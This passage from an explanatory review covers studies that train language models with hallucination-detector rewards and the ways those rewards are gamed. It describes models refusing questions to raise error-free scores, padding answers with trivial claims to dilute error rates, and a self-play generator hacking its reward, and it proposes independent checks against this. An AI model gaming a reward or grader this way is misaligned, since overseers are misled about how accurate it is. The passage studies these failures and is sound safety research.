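The model improved in both respects on biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong. On LongFact, where about 90 per cent were already right, it lost three supported claims for every unsupported one it removed. The other model, MiMo-7B, lost supported claims on all three tests.

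The share of biographies with no errors rose from 5 to 44 per cent for Qwen3-4B. But the scoring counts a refusal with no claims as fully correct, and the researchers read the answers and found that the model had refused about 30 per cent of the questions. Refusals could therefore account for about 30 of the 44 percentage points. The researchers also tried rewarding answers for making as many claims as the original model's answers. The answers got longer, but accuracy was lower than with the other options.

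For short questions, the same study gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. By the reasoning behind Kalai and colleagues' thresholds, a model scores best under these rewards if it answers whenever it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. After training, Qwen3-4B attempted about 15 per cent of the SimpleQA questions and got about 12 per cent of those right. The size of the reward for refusing seems to have determined how often the model guessed.

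Refusals can also depend on the prompt. In another experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

### Penalties for a medical model

The company Baichuan combined several countermeasures in a medical model. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward equal to a task score, based on a list of clinical criteria, minus a penalty for claims that the detector labels false or uncertain.

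To prevent padding, the training program merges claims with similar meanings. If the 20 extra claims in the earlier example were five facts in four wordings each, merging would leave 15 claims and a rate of 20 per cent instead of 10. The program also weights each claim, which is meant to make errors in central statements count for more. However, the weight depends on how closely the claim matches a sentence in the answer, not on whether it helps to answer the question. Twenty different trivial facts, each in its own sentence, would keep almost their full weight and still bring the rate down to about 10 per cent. The penalty formula therefore doesn't discourage this kind of padding, though the task score may.

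A second measure is meant to stop the model from becoming too cautious. The penalty is close to zero if the task score is below 0.75, and close to its full size above 0.95, so the model gains almost nothing by making a poor answer safer. When errors are common, however, an answer with a lower task score can earn a higher total reward. If 30 per cent of the claims are false, an answer with a task score of 0.75 earns about 0.75, while one with a task score of 0.95 earns only 0.65. Without the penalty, roughly 8 per cent of the model's claims were false or uncertain, and at that rate the better answer still earns more.

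With the penalty, the share of claims that the grading detector marked as false fell from 4.68 to 2.45 per cent, while the score on HealthBench, a general medical test, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. The training detector reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar wording, so it could confuse two statements that differed only in a dose. The grading detector was an upgraded version of the same system that ran a new search for every claim, so it would catch that mistake but not errors that both versions make.

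Dou and colleagues also compared the remaining false claims with the model's apparent internal knowledge. The claims matched that knowledge in 44.9 per cent of cases, a larger share than before training. In these cases the internal knowledge itself seems to be wrong, so detectors based on the model's uncertainty would probably miss a larger share of false claims than before.

### Rewarding a checklist

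Some of the researchers behind the 2025 study tried a more direct way to reward useful content. For each training question, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash list the points that a good answer should cover. GPT-OSS-120B merged the lists into a checklist of up to 25 points, some required and some optional. Their preferred reward was:

reward = 0.5 × fully supported + 0.4 × checklist coverage + 0.1 × preference

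The first term is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are added, an answer with one unsupported sentence can still score up to 0.5.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two LLM judges. The last column, from a separate test, gives the share of creative-writing tasks on which a judge preferred the model's text to a fixed comparison model's.

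| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist covered | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 21% |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 11% |
| Support, detail and preference | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 21% |
| Support, checklist and preference | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 29% |
| Checklist only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 38% |

Rewarding only support made the model write half as many factual sentences and leave out more of what the question called for. Rewarding only the checklist had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved on the original model on every measure, but 42 per cent of the answers still contained an unsupported sentence, compared with 19 per cent for the support-only model. Which of the two models is better depends on how much harm an error would do.

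Averaged over four tests, the support-only reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 21 to 41 per cent and lowered coverage from 46 to 33 per cent. The average probably overstates the loss of coverage caused by this reward, because about 70 per cent of the loss comes from biographies written without a source. Coverage on those fell from 39 per cent to below 5 per cent with every reward, even the one for coverage alone, so something other than the support reward must have caused most of that drop. The loss on FACTS Grounding is better evidence that the support reward lowers coverage, and it also appeared with a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

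### Who checked the results

| Study | Detector in training | Detector in grading | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | VeriScore with Llama-3.3-70B | Original VeriScore; GPT-4o for preference | None |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | None reported |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B for FACTS Grounding; Gemini 2.5 Pro with search for the other long answers | Refusals only |
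| Dou and colleagues | Baichuan's claim checker, with stored verdicts | The same system with GPT-5 and fresh searches | None reported for claims |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) | An unnamed LLM judge | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, with the same prompt as in training | None reported |

None of the five studies reports human labels for the trained models' claims. Without them, nobody knows whether the graders became less sensitive as training changed the errors. The falls in the measured rates are large, and some were measured with graders from a different company, so they are probably not all false, but their exact size is much less certain.

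The FACTS Grounding result in the 2025 study is the least independent, because GPT-OSS-120B provided both the reward and the grade. Chen, Asai and colleagues' result is stronger because the graders came from another company and applied a stricter rule. But those graders were also language models comparing claims with retrieved text, so they could share some of the training detector's weaknesses.

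### Training the detector against a generator

If training exposes a detector's weak points, developers could look for them first and train the detector to handle them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the same small model, a generator and a detector. The generator writes hallucinated answers to questions that come with source documents, and the detector tries to catch them.

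The generator and the detector take turns training. While the generator trains, the detector stays fixed and judges each of the generator's answers ten times. If the detector catches the hallucination in 3 of the 10 attempts, the generator's reward is 0.7. If it never catches the hallucination, the reward is 0, because the researchers want errors that are hard but still possible to learn from. The generator then stays fixed while the detector trains on a mixture of the generator's hallucinations and sound answers.

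On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 detection tasks, the average F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) of a detector built on Qwen3-4B rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When the generator never changed, the detector reached 83.3 after one round but dropped to 73.6 after the second. The detector therefore needed new kinds of error to keep improving, although it gained less than two points in total.

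The generator also hacked its reward by writing answers that were not hallucinations. The easiest way to avoid detection is to answer accurately, and the program would label an accurate answer as a hallucination that the detector had missed. Yang and colleagues therefore added automatic checks. A response could earn a reward only if it lacked the correct answer or named something that was in neither the question nor the documents. They also penalised refusals and trivial answers. Without the first of these checks, the generator earned the maximum reward, but none of the 10 responses examined by hand was a hallucination. With all the safeguards, 9 of 10 were hallucinations, though the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 per cent.

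These experiments measure detection, not whether a model trained against the improved detector would hallucinate less. The generator's errors are also deliberate, and earlier results on injected errors suggest that a detector trained on such errors may do worse on natural ones.

A probe's output can also serve as the reward, as in Prasad and colleagues' *Features as Rewards*. Training may change the activations that the probe uses without making the statements truer, so it is safer to apply the probe to a fixed copy of the model as it processes the answers. The model being trained could still learn to write false statements that the probe misses.

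A detector that is harder to fool therefore solves only part of the problem. It leaves fewer false statements for training to reward, and probably makes the remaining ones harder to exploit. It doesn't prevent padding, short answers or answers to a different question, because even a perfect detector wouldn't flag these. Wang, Tian and colleagues also warn that a model and its evaluator may end up with the same blind spots when they adapt to each other, instead of removing them.

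### Safeguards

The final test needs a detector that gets its evidence differently from the one used in training. If the training detector split answers into claims and searched the web, the tester could use short questions with an answer key, look up citations in a database, or apply a probe on a separate model. Replacing one LLM judge with another that reads the same search results is a weaker check. The developers should also not use the final detector to set the reward's weights or decide when to stop training, since each such decision partly optimizes the model to pass that detector.

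People also need to label a new sample of the trained model's answers, along with the original model's answers to the same questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues considered human checking too expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per long answer. At that price, checking 200 answers from each model would cost about $1,600. They used 72 high-end graphics processors to run the reinforcement learning and its detector, so checking the final model seems affordable, even if checking every version would not be.

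Finally, the tester should count the supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals for both models. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each answer should judge whether the answer addresses the question. In the padding example, the tester would count 3 unsupported claims both before and after training.
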